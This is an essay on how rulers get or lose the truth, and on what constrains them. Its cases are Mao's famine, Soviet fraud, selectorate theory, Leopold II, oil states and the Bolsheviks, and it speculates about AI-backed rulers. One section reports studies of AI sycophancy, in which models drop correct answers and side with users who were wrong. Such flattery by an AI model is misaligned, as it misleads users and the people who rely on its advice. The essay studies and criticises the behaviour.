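Mao had a chance to change course in the summer of 1959. That April he had written to officials at every level, asking them to report exactly what they harvested. In the letter, later published in a Red Guard collection as *Intra Party Correspondence* (Mao, 1959), he admitted that pressure from above caused many false claims.

In July the party's leaders met in the mountain resort of Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Great Leap and the widespread false reporting of harvests, but he did not mention famine.

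Mao replied on 23 July in his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (Mao, 1959). He told his colleagues to listen to unpleasant words and rejected the idea that nobody could contradict him. He also took the main blame for a disastrous steelmaking drive that had involved 90 million people. But it was dangerous to be seen as a rightist in China, and he warned some of the critics that they were only "thirty kilometres away from the rightists".

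Peng, the defence minister who had complained about false figures, soon lost his post, as did his allies, and Mao began a harsh campaign against "rightists" throughout the party. Bernstein reports that, in 1961, 70% of a group of 3.65 million officials turned out to have been wrongly labelled. County officials who saw what happened to Peng had good reason to keep supplying false figures. Fan and colleagues estimate that 4 million people died in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

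### How much Mao knew

Fan and colleagues argue that Mao and the central government did not know about the famine until late 1960. As evidence, they compare how much grain Beijing moved out of each province with how much provincial officials sold back to villages, which they could decide without telling Beijing. By 1959, provinces with worse famine were selling more grain back, but Beijing did not start favouring those provinces in its transfers until 1961.

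This shows who acted on the famine, but not necessarily who knew about it. A government that knew and thought the deaths were worth it could have moved grain in the same way. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) offers another explanation, that the procurement system was too rigid to respond to a bad harvest. Fan and colleagues reply that it had responded to floods in 1954, when Beijing took less grain from the flooded provinces.

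Mao's reaction once he learned more is better evidence of his ignorance. In October 1960 he received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture where about a million people had died, and it shocked him. He sent colleagues to investigate the countryside and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests he did not trust his government to tell him. China's grain imports then rose from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961.

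Dikötter disagrees. In *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book, he calls the idea that the state took too much grain by mistake "largely a myth", at most partly true for autumn 1958. He cites a secret meeting in March 1959 at which Mao told the party to procure up to a third of the grain and said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Bernstein reads the remark as hyperbole, because Mao had shown real concern about starvation a few months earlier and did so again soon afterwards. Even so, Bernstein thinks it may have encouraged subordinates to take grain from starving people. When subordinates are afraid to ask a ruler what he meant, they may act on an exaggeration as if it were an order.

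Mao's concern also shows how much he had been told, which counts against him. Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) notes that in late 1958 Mao condemned the overwork and starvation that the Leap had already caused, and recognised that officials' fear of being called rightists was largely to blame. After Lushan he revived both the Leap's policies and that fear. According to Fan and colleagues, a few officials did report grain shortages to Beijing in 1959. Beijing told them to solve the problem themselves, and several months later they reported that they had, although the famine was getting worse.

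Mao therefore probably did not know how many people were dying in early 1960, but he had good reason to suspect both that people were lying to him and why. Ó Gráda's phrase "culpable ignorance" fits this evidence better than innocence or a plan to starve millions. Mao may have sincerely wanted a richer China throughout, but he didn't want to hear that his way of pursuing it had failed.

### Meat in Ryazan

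Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the Soviet region of Ryazan. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) describes how the region's party chief, Aleksei Larionov, promised to produce 150,000 tons of meat in 1959, three times the annual plan. The region had agreed to half that amount until an emissary of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked for more. Larionov's men seized livestock from farms and families, and he threatened to throw an official out of the window for raising the question of deception. In December he announced that Ryazan had met its target, but it had produced only about 60,000 tons. Larionov killed himself in September 1960 as the fraud came to light, and Khrushchev's colleagues used the affair against Khrushchev when they removed him in 1964.

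Gorlizki doubts that pressure alone explains the fraud in Ryazan. The party chief in Kirov, a similar region, also bullied subordinates to produce more meat, but officials there cheated much less. In Ryazan, the leading officials had worked together for about a decade and trusted one another to keep quiet. So subordinates can deceive a ruler out of loyalty to each other as well as out of fear.

### Whether powerful people stop listening

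Power might also make rulers worse at using the truth when they hear it. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments in which people made judgements and could revise them after receiving advice. Most people gave more weight to experts than to novices, but people who felt powerful discounted both, apparently because they felt more confident and more competitive towards their advisers.

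A 2011 paper by See, Morrison and colleagues had reported a similar pattern, and its evidence included co-workers' ratings of professionals. That support matters because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had falsified data in other papers, which she denies. The experiments also share the weaknesses of power priming.

There is weaker evidence that powerful people are worse at seeing another person's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked 57 students to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Among those who had just recalled having power over someone, 33% drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of those who had recalled someone having power over them. Another experiment in the same paper tested whether people who felt powerful were more likely to assume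 that a colleague would recognise their sarcasm. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated that experiment with roughly 3,000 people and found almost no effect.

The explanation of what happened in China would hold even if these experiments were wrong, because officials who fear for their jobs will mislead even a ruler who listens carefully.

### Whether AI would tell rulers the truth

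An AI adviser has no career to protect and no family to worry about. It could estimate a harvest from satellite images, without asking anyone whose job depended on the answer. But companies train AI models partly on what people approve of, which can teach a model to please its user much as promotions taught Chinese officials to please Mao. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users.

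This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three leading models questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases a model abandoned a correct one.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines personal advice, where flattery is harder to detect. The 11 models tested endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by readers. The models sided with the poster about half the time.

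The researchers then ran experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

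Flattery has a similar effect on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. They tended to see that chatbot as unbiased and one that disagreed with them as biased.

These experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. They also measured what people thought and intended after a short conversation, not what they did months later. But the participants presumably had friends and relatives who could tell them they were wrong. A ruler surrounded by frightened people might have nobody to correct the AI's flattery. Rulers could also choose which AI to consult, and if they are like the participants, they will tend to choose one that flatters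 them and think it objective.

A ruler who wanted the truth could ask an AI to argue against their plans, hide from it which side they favoured, and compare its answers with those of other models. Getting candour this way would be far easier than getting it from a county official who might be tortured for it. An AI much more capable than its owner might not be honest, but even today's systems could help a ruler who is ignorant and wants to know.

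Honest AI advisers would be less useful to a ruler who refuses to hear the truth. An honest AI could have told Mao that the 1958 harvest was closer to 200 million tons than 425 million. But by April 1959 Mao already understood that pressure from above produced false reports, and within a few months he had increased the pressure. He had to humiliate his defence minister in front of the party's leaders to silence him. A ruler could silence an AI adviser by changing its instructions, and nobody else would need to know that it had objected.

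## How fear of their subjects, and need of them, shape what rulers do

Mao's officials lied to him because he could ruin them. The people around a ruler can also ruin the ruler, and a ruler who expects this may attack them first. But a ruler who depends on other people has a selfish reason to look after them. Someone with a decisive advantage in AI would not need to fear or please anyone, and so would lose both a motive for cruelty and a motive for kindness.

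### What happens to rulers who lose power

Many rulers have good reason to fear overthrow. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, records how leaders in 188 countries lost power between 1875 and 2004, and the worst thing that happened to each within a year of losing it. It calls a leader's exit irregular if it broke the country's rules or conventions, as coups, revolts and assassinations do.

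| Fate within a year | Regular exit (1,893 leaders) | Irregular exit at the hands of domestic opponents (567 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 93% | 19% |
| Exile | 5% | 43% |
| Prison | 2% | 18% |
| Death | 0.2% | 20% |

The 38% who went to prison or died are a better guide to what rulers fear, because exile can be comfortable and some exiles return to power. Leaders who had taken power irregularly were more than three times as likely as others to lose it that way. Haiti lost eight presidents between December 1908 and July 1915. Four went into exile, an explosion killed another, and a crowd dragged the last out of the French legation and tore him to pieces.

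Fear of this kind can harm people outside the ruler's circle. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that leaders from 1919 to 2003 who started international conflicts were less likely to lose power irregularly, such as through a coup, while leaders whose countries were attacked had no such advantage. He suggests that a leader who fears a coup can use a war to send dangerous officers to the front. In 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, sent troops into Tanzania to pursue soldiers who had mutinied. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanians had fought, and concluded that Amin's men had executed them. Tanzania then invaded Uganda, and Amin fled in 1979.

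Another possible explanation for the statistics is that leaders who already feel safe at home are freer to start wars. But that doesn't easily explain Amin's case, because his army was in revolt.

### Emperors and kings

Roman emperors were in even more danger than modern dictators. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which 43 of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius were murdered, killed themselves or died in battle. The risk was highest just after an emperor took the throne, then fell over the next 13 years. Emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who gained it in other ways.

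European monarchs were safer. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 who ruled between 600 and 1800 and found that 15% of their deaths were murders, according to the University of Cambridge. That is about 10 murders for every 1,000 years of rule, a higher rate than in the most violent parts of the world today.

Much of the danger came from uncertainty about who would rule next. If a king had no clear heir, his nobles had little reason to stay loyal as he aged, because nobody could promise to reward them after his death. But naming an heir created a person who would gain from killing the king. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested whether primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eased both problems. The nobles would know whom to support, and a son could usually wait for his father to die, whereas a brother of about the king's age might not outlive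 him.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years |
| Election, usually by nobles | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years |
| Eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years |

Primogeniture may have been easier to adopt in kingdoms that were already stable. To allow for this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same states, and estimated that the risk of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. Monarchs in states with parliaments were also safer, but that difference disappeared in the same kind of comparison.

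The kings' rivals were almost always members of the elite. Kokkonen and Sundell found hardly any cases in which peasants or townspeople deposed a monarch. Rulers therefore mostly fear generals, ministers and relatives, even when ordinary people suffer as a result.

Ordinary people did benefit when power passed smoothly. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how a monarch's death could set off both civil and international wars. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell report that primogeniture went with fewer civil wars after a monarch's death in 27 European monarchies. But this research measured how long kings lasted and how often wars broke out, not how kings treated their subjects between successions. The kings were also safer because they had accepted a limit on their power. They could no longer choose their heirs, and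 the nobles had something to gain by waiting. A ruler kept safe by AI would not have to accept such a limit.

### Whether safety makes rulers milder

The Roman emperor Augustus is the best-known example of a killer who grew milder once he had beaten his rivals. In late 43 BC, when he was 20 and known as Octavian, he shared power with Mark Antony and Lepidus. The three men published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, a practice called proscription. The ancient historian Appian put the number of victims at about 300 senators and 2,000 members of the class below them. The victims included Cicero, Rome's most famous orator.

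Octavian defeated Antony in 31 BC and took the name Augustus four years later. He never published such lists again. He let many former enemies pursue careers under him, and he ruled until he died at 75.

Other things had changed for Augustus besides his safety. In 43 BC, when he was still called Octavian, he and his allies also needed money to pay their armies, and they took it from the estates of the people they killed. After Antony's death, he had the treasure of Egypt, and many of the men who might have opposed him were already dead. The philosopher Seneca held Augustus up as an example to the young emperor Nero, but added that he would not call exhausted cruelty mercy.

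Augustus also had reason to be afraid. Senators had murdered his adoptive father, Julius Caesar, for behaving too much like a king, and Augustus took care to treat the Senate with respect. When he discovered plots, he had some of the plotters killed. His career supports the idea that rulers kill less when they have fewer enemies and enough money. But it is poor evidence about a ruler with no enemies, because Augustus may have held back partly because he remembered Caesar's murder.

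Joseph Stalin's cruelty is harder to attribute to fear. By 1930 he had expelled Leon Trotsky from the Soviet Union and driven Nikolai Bukharin, his last major rival, out of the leadership. Yet during the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, his police arrested about 1.5 million people and shot about 680,000 of them, by their own records. An order of July 1937 set quotas for how many people each region should shoot and how many it should send to camps. Most of the victims were ordinary people who could not have threatened him.

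Historians disagree about why Stalin carried out the purges. Robert Conquest argued in *The Great Terror* (1968) that Stalin wanted total personal control and set out to destroy anyone who might limit it, including loyal communists. J. Arch Getty, in *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985), saw less planning and more of a struggle between Moscow and regional party bosses who ignored its orders. Soviet archives that opened later contain lists of tens of thousands of people whose punishment Stalin personally approved. He was clearly in charge, although regional bosses did ask for permission to punish more people than their quotas allowed.

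The Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk thinks that Stalin expected a war and wanted to kill anyone who might help the enemy. Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, defended the killings on the same grounds in old age. James Harris adds in *The Great Fear* (2016) that Stalin believed in plots partly because his police kept reporting them. He had pressed them to find conspirators, and this led them to report false plots, much as pressure on Mao's officials led them to report grain that didn't exist.

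Khlevniuk and Harris both attribute the Terror to fear, even though the plots were mostly imaginary. Stalin halted it in November 1938, and the number of people shot fell from more than 300,000 that year to fewer than 3,000 the next. This drop suggests that he controlled the Terror and did not have a constant appetite for killing. But war was even closer in 1939, so if Stalin was preparing for it, he must have thought that he had already killed enough people.

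A ruler may feel unsafe long after other people think he is safe. Some writers expect that a ruler with nothing to fear would become kinder. Stalin is not a counterexample, because he still depended on soldiers and guards who could have killed him, and he faced hostile states on two sides. But if Conquest is right that Stalin wanted control for its own sake, removing the danger would not have been enough to make him kinder.

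### What rulers do for people they need

Selectorate theory tries to predict whom a ruler will look after. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing the privileges of power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues assume that leaders want above all to stay in power, and use the sizes of these two groups to explain what policies leaders choose.

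Suppose a ruler has a budget of 1,000 a year and can either divide it among the supporters who keep the ruler in power or spend it all on public goods, such as roads and courts, that are worth 5 to each person in the country. If the supporters are 10 generals, each would get 100 in cash, so they would prefer the cash. If they are 1,000 voters, each would get only 1, so they would prefer the public goods. With 200 supporters, the two options are worth the same, because each would get 5 in cash. Above that number, even a completely selfish ruler would choose public goods, which people outside the group of supporters can use too.

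The ruler with 10 generals does not have to give them the whole budget. Suppose 1,000 officers could do the generals' jobs. A rival offers each general 100 to change sides this year, but will then choose a new inner circle, in which each general has only a 1% chance of a place. If the generals look five years ahead, and the rival would later pay the same yearly amount v that the ruler pays now, they stay loyal when

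5v ≥ 100 + 0.01 × 4v

The ruler can keep ten generals from joining a rival by paying each about 20 a year, so the ruler spends roughly 200 and keeps 800. If only 20 officers could do the job, each general would have an even chance of a place under the rival, and the ruler would have to pay each about 33. Rulers therefore prefer a small coalition whose members they can replace from a large pool.

Rulers differ in what they do with the remaining 800. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats who used this freedom for the public good, but thinks such people are rare. He adds that some rulers who sincerely wanted to help the poor, such as Mao and Fidel Castro, had bad ideas about how to do it.

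He also says that new autocrats are at high risk of losing office in their first year or two, so they have reason to behave like democrats until they are secure. Those who survive this period are then much safer than elected leaders. An autocrat who starts well and turns brutal, as Mugabe seemed to, can therefore look corrupted by power when he may have been waiting until he was secure.

If obedient AI guarded the ruler and ran the country, the ruler might need no coalition at all. The ruler would then keep all 1,000 and would not need to bribe generals or build roads. Selectorate theory explains policy by what leaders must do to stay in power, so it makes no prediction about such a ruler, whose generosity would depend only on personal preference.

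The theory is hard to test because nobody can directly count the people a leader depends on. Bueno de Mesquita uses a standard democracy score as a stand-in for the size of the coalition. But democracies also have courts, a free press and opposition parties, any of which might be why they govern better.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Comparing how Leopold II ruled two countries avoids some of the problems of comparing different rulers. He was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, under a constitution that made him share power with an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where no parliament could overrule him.

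In Belgium, Leopold supported public works, wider education and an 1889 law that banned work for children under 12, according to Bueno de Mesquita. In the Congo, which he never visited, his agents forced people to collect rubber. Soldiers in his private army, the Force Publique, earned low wages plus commissions on what they delivered. They beat, mutilated and killed people who missed their quotas, and cut off hands as proof that they had killed rebels. Nobody counted the dead, but a common but disputed estimate is that killing, hunger, disease and a falling birth rate reduced the population by about 10 million.

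Leopold treated Belgians and Congolese very differently during the same years, so neither his age nor his time in power can explain the contrast. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the Congo came closest to revealing the real Leopold, because he could choose how to govern there.

But the Congo differed from Belgium in many ways besides having no parliament. Leopold and his agents were Europeans ruling Africans at a time when racism was widespread in Europe. Leopold was thousands of kilometres from the violence. Rubber offered enormous profits to anyone who could force people to collect it for nothing. A ruler with the same absolute power over Belgium might have behaved better than Leopold did in the Congo, because he would have thought of his subjects as his own people and seen them suffer.

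To test whether racism explains how Leopold ruled the Congo, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese who ruled the country from 1965 to 1997. Like Leopold, Mobutu depended on a small group of supporters. He looted the state, and torture was worse under him than in most of Africa. So racism isn't necessary for a ruler to plunder the Congo. It may still have made Leopold's rule deadlier, since Bueno de Mesquita holds Mobutu responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions.

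In 1908 international outrage forced Leopold to hand the Congo to the Belgian state. Bueno de Mesquita considers Belgian rule a significant improvement. The new rulers were just as foreign and distant as Leopold, but they answered to a parliament. However, forcing people to collect wild rubber also became less profitable, because plantations in Asia soon undercut it.

Leopold's good record in Belgium is weaker evidence for the theory. Early in his reign, only 137,000 of nearly 6 million Belgians could vote, so a winning coalition can have included few of the workers whom the new laws protected. Much of the labour legislation came after March 1886, when strikes and riots spread through the industrial south. Belgium's leaders may have acted more because they feared a revolution than because they needed workers' votes. Fear, which made Amin start a war, can also lead rulers to make concessions.

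### Famine and elections

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Elected governments need votes, while newspapers and opposition parties make it hard for them to ignore starvation or remain unaware of it. Sen also pointed out that preventing a famine is usually cheap, because famines threaten only a small part of the population, and paid work on public projects lets those people buy food. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1973, the authorities gave such work to about 5 million people.

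Sen's favourite comparison is India before and after independence. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed 2 to 3 million people. India has had serious droughts and food shortages since 1947, but no famine on that scale, while China had the Great Leap famine. India was still very poor for most of that period, so wealth does not explain the difference.

Critics have found cases that fit Sen's claim less well. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when war and famine killed huge numbers of people in the south. Niger had one in 2005, when its president played down a severe food crisis. Sen's defenders can answer that these were not functioning democracies, but if they treat every famine as proof of that, no evidence could count against the claim. Sudan's case fits selectorate theory better, because its government could stay in power without the votes of the starving southerners.

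Elections also seem to protect people better from sudden disasters than from slow ones. Chronic hunger rarely gets the kind of news coverage that could bring down a government. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in the Great Leap famine.

### States that live on oil

Oil states come closest to showing how rulers behave when they do not need their subjects' work, because a few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can keep an oilfield running. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that states that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money let their rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. Bueno de Mesquita thinks that rulers with plenty of natural resources are especially likely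 to respond to a threat by shrinking the coalition that keeps them in power. He argues that Mobutu could do this because copper and foreign aid gave him money without his having to raise taxes on labour.

Other researchers doubt that oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. Oil seems most dangerous where a ruler controls the money before anyone else is strong enough to demand a share.

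Rulers who control their country's oil money use it very differently. Kuwait's ruling family gives citizens free health care and schooling and does not tax their incomes, although the foreign workers who make up most of the population get far less. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's family became extremely rich after oil production grew rapidly in the 1990s, while most of the population stayed poor. Neither family needed its people's taxes, so the difference must come from something else, such as personal values, tradition or the number of citizens who could cause trouble.

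Fear still accounts for some of the generosity in these countries. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had seen crowds drive out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt within a month of each other. A ruler who could not be driven out would not have had that reason to spend.

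## Revolutionary parties that took power for a good cause

Revolutionaries often overthrow rulers like Mobutu in the name of the people those rulers robbed. A vanguard party is a disciplined revolutionary minority that claims to rule on behalf of a people or class until they can rule themselves. It is the closest historical match to a small group that might take control of advanced AI to benefit everyone. Several AI companies already say that benefiting everyone is the purpose of their work.

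### Lenin's case for a vanguard

Vladimir Lenin wrote *What Is to Be Done?* in 1902, when Russia had no parliament and the tsar's police arrested people for organising workers. Some socialists wanted a broad workers' organisation that would elect its officers, register its members and publish its accounts. Lenin replied that the police could easily infiltrate such an organisation, take its money and arrest its best people. After each round of arrests, beginners had to start again. Lenin wanted a small, secretive core of full-time revolutionaries who had trained for years in evading the police, surrounded by more loosely organised trade unions and reading circles. He denied that the core's members would do everyone else's thinking.

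Lenin admired the democracy of the German Social Democrats, whose members could follow their leaders' conduct in the press and at public meetings, then decide whether to elect them. But a Russian revolutionary had to hide his identity from most of his own comrades, so Lenin called party elections in Russia a "useless and harmful toy". He said trust between comrades would take their place, and that real revolutionaries "will stop at nothing" to get rid of an unworthy member.

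Lenin's advice was sound for people hunted by secret police, but his argument for it depended on that threat. Once his party governed Russia, it no longer had to hide, and by his own reasoning it could have adopted the German methods he admired.

### Bakunin and Luxemburg

In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had predicted that such a government would oppress the people. Karl Marx's followers said that workers would run the new state. Bakunin answered that these workers would "cease to be workers" once they ruled and would look down on everyone still in the factories. The Marxists also promised to rule only until the people had enough education to do without them, but Bakunin thought that every dictatorship aims only to perpetuate itself. He expected anyone with power over others to become an oppressor, so he did not consider Marxists unusually wicked.

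In his *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, written in 1874 and 1875, Marx copied out long passages of the book and replied to them. He argued that a worker in government remains a worker, just as a factory owner who joins the town council remains a capitalist. But the owner keeps his factory and therefore his old interests, while a worker who becomes a full-time official leaves the factory and depends on the office for a living. Marx also said that Bakunin would stop worrying if he knew how managers worked in cooperative factories, but that example is reassuring only if the workers can dismiss the manager.

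Bakunin made an exception for his own friends. He planned a secret society that would guide the revolution through what he called a "collective dictatorship". He thought it would be harmless because its members would hold no state office.

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born leader of the German far left, supported the Russian Revolution but criticised it from a German prison in 1918. In *The Russian Revolution*, she accepted that a socialist government would have to use force against people who sabotaged it. But she objected that Lenin and his colleague Leon Trotsky had removed public control, writing that "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently." She argued that nobody had a ready-made plan for socialism, so a government could find its mistakes only if people were free to point them out. Without elections and a free press, she warned, a few dozen leaders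 would govern and occasionally invite workers to applaud them.

Luxemburg blamed the circumstances of the Bolsheviks, Lenin's party, more than their character. Russia was exhausted by war and partly under German occupation, and she thought creating a fine democracy there would take superhuman effort. In her view, the danger would begin when the Bolsheviks made "a virtue of necessity" and turned their emergency measures into principles.

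*How British communists responded to Rosa Luxemburg's 1918 criticism* (Workers' Liberty, 2019) reprints a reply in which a communist reviewer objected that Luxemburg had not known all the facts while in prison. She did get some details wrong, but she made her forecast more than two years before the Bolsheviks banned organised dissent within their own party. Communist East Germany later honoured her with an annual parade. In January 1988, dissidents there displayed her sentence about freedom, and the police arrested many of them.

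### The Bolsheviks from 1917 to 1921

The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, on 7 November 1917. Two days later they issued a decree that let them close hostile newspapers and included a promise to repeal it once normal conditions returned. Within two weeks of taking power, five members of the party's Central Committee resigned because Lenin would not share power with other socialist parties. Several ministers resigned too, warning that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only through political terror.

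In December, the government created the Cheka, a political police force, to fight counter-revolution and sabotage. The government faced a real emergency. Luxemburg, who was no defender of the police, wrote that the middle classes had boycotted the new government for months and crippled the railways, the post and the administration. At first the Cheka could confiscate property and withdraw ration cards, but had to send suspects to tribunals. In February 1918, with the German army advancing, it began shooting people without trial. That August, an assassin killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka, another attacker wounded Lenin, and the government proclaimed a "Red Terror". Officials admitted to about 13,000 executions by 1920, but historians' estimates start at around 50,000.

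The emergency is a much less convincing reason for closing the Constituent Assembly, which voters had elected in late November to write a constitution. Before taking power, the Bolsheviks had criticized the previous government for delaying it. They won about a quarter of the votes, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had wide peasant support, won about 40%. In January 1918 the Bolsheviks let the assembly sit once, then shut it down. Troops fired on a march in its support.

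Trotsky argued that the election results were out of date. The Socialist Revolutionaries' left wing had grown, but the right wing still held three-quarters of the places on the party's list. Many peasants had also voted before they understood what had happened in the capital. Luxemburg found this quite convincing and drew the obvious conclusion that the Bolsheviks should have held new elections. Trotsky concluded instead that elected bodies were too slow to keep up with a revolution. But Russia had an armistice with Germany and the anti-Bolshevik "White" armies were still small, so the assembly was a greater threat to the Bolsheviks' hold on power than to the country.

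The Bolsheviks did not defer to the soviets either, though they called these workers' and soldiers' councils a higher form of democracy. When rival socialists won elections to many city soviets in the spring of 1918, the Bolsheviks disbanded a number of those soviets. By summer, they governed alone and were fighting a civil war that could easily have destroyed them.

The last large White army left Russia in November 1920. In March 1921, sailors rebelled at the Kronstadt naval base near Petrograd. Trotsky had once called them the pride of the revolution. They demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, free speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners. The government blamed French spies and a White general, though the general was an artillery specialist whom the Bolsheviks had posted to Kronstadt.

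The historian Paul Avrich, in *Kronstadt 1921* (1970), found that Russian exiles had discussed a rising at Kronstadt, but found no proof that they started the one that took place. He sympathised with the sailors but still thought the Bolsheviks had reason to crush them. Peasants were in revolt across the country, and once the ice melted, foreign ships could have supplied the fortress, which commanded the approach to Petrograd. The Red Army stormed it across the ice, and the authorities sentenced more than 2,000 rebels to death. The danger to the government was real, although its claim that exiles had plotted the revolt was mostly false. The government could have held the elections the sailors demanded, but it would probably have lost.

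While the fighting went on, the Bolsheviks held a party congress that ordered all factions to dissolve. Until then, members had openly organised around rival programmes, but Lenin argued that enemies would exploit any split. A secret clause let the Central Committee expel even its own members by a two-thirds vote. Karl Radek, a delegate who would die in one of Stalin's labour camps in 1939, said he sensed that the rule might be turned against its supporters, but he voted for it because he thought the party was in danger.

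Lenin may have meant the ban on factions to be limited, since he rejected a proposal to stop members from electing future congresses on rival platforms. But Stalin used it against his opponents in the 1920s, and it lasted almost until the Soviet Union collapsed. Censorship lasted nearly as long. The Cheka was replaced in 1922 by a permanent political police, whose successors carried out Stalin's Great Terror. In 1902 Lenin had offered the readiness of comrades to remove a bad leader as a safeguard in place of elections. The ban weakened that safeguard, because members could no longer organise to remove one.

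### The iron law of oligarchy

A party can lose its internal democracy without any emergency. The sociologist Robert Michels argued this in *Political Parties* (1911), using the German party that Lenin admired as his example. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few people, however democratic its principles.

A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything in meetings, so it hires full-time officials. They learn how to negotiate, run a newspaper and manage the money. Ordinary members don't have time to learn these skills and are often grateful that someone else will do the work. The officials soon know more than anyone who might replace them, and they control what members read about the party. They also depend on their posts for income and standing. A metalworker who has spent 20 years as a party secretary does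 not want to go back to the foundry, so he becomes cautious about anything that might endanger the organisation, including the revolution it was founded to bring about.

This explains, step by step, how Bakunin's prediction could come true. Lenin had noticed the same facts and approved of them. In 1902 he described how opponents in the German parliament taunted the Social Democrats for keeping the same few leaders for decades, but he took the leaders' long careers as a sign of political maturity.

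Michels found a strong tendency towards oligarchy, but it has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties had competed for decades and regularly voted each other out. The Bolsheviks banned permanent factions like these within their own party in 1921. Oligarchy inside a party also does much less damage when the party itself can lose power. The German Social Democrats had entrenched leaders, for example, but those leaders could not have members shot.

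### Why revolutionary regimes last

Revolutionary vanguards promise to hand power back, but their dictatorships last unusually long. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of *Revolution and Dictatorship* by the political scientists Levitsky and Way (2022), identifies 20 of the 355 autocracies since 1900 as products of violent social revolution.

| | Revolutionary autocracies | Other autocracies |
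|---|---|---|
| Average time in power | Nearly 40 years | 15 years |
| Share lasting 30 years or more | 71% | 19% |

The averages come from The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020), which reports on a study, *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues. Assuming a constant yearly risk of collapse, the shares in the table imply that about 1.1% of revolutionary autocracies fall each year, compared with 5.4% of the others. The gap remains when the researchers control for wealth, economic growth, oil and the type of regime.

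Levitsky and Way attribute this to the violence that follows a revolution. The new rulers seize property or attack religion, which provokes armed resistance at home and often abroad. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Some regimes lose, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia. In those that win, the leaders have learned to stick together, built a loyal army and police force, and destroyed the churches, parties and landowners that could have opposed them.

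A war of this kind is a real emergency, but the rulers' own policies help to cause it. The Bolsheviks abolished private property and repudiated Russia's foreign debts, and then had to fight White armies backed by Britain, France, Japan and the United States. Levitsky and Way attribute such early radicalism to ideology, because a ruler who cared only about keeping power would have avoided such risks. That counts against the idea that these leaders were cynics from the start. But even leaders who sincerely believe in their programme can start a war that leaves nobody able to remove them.

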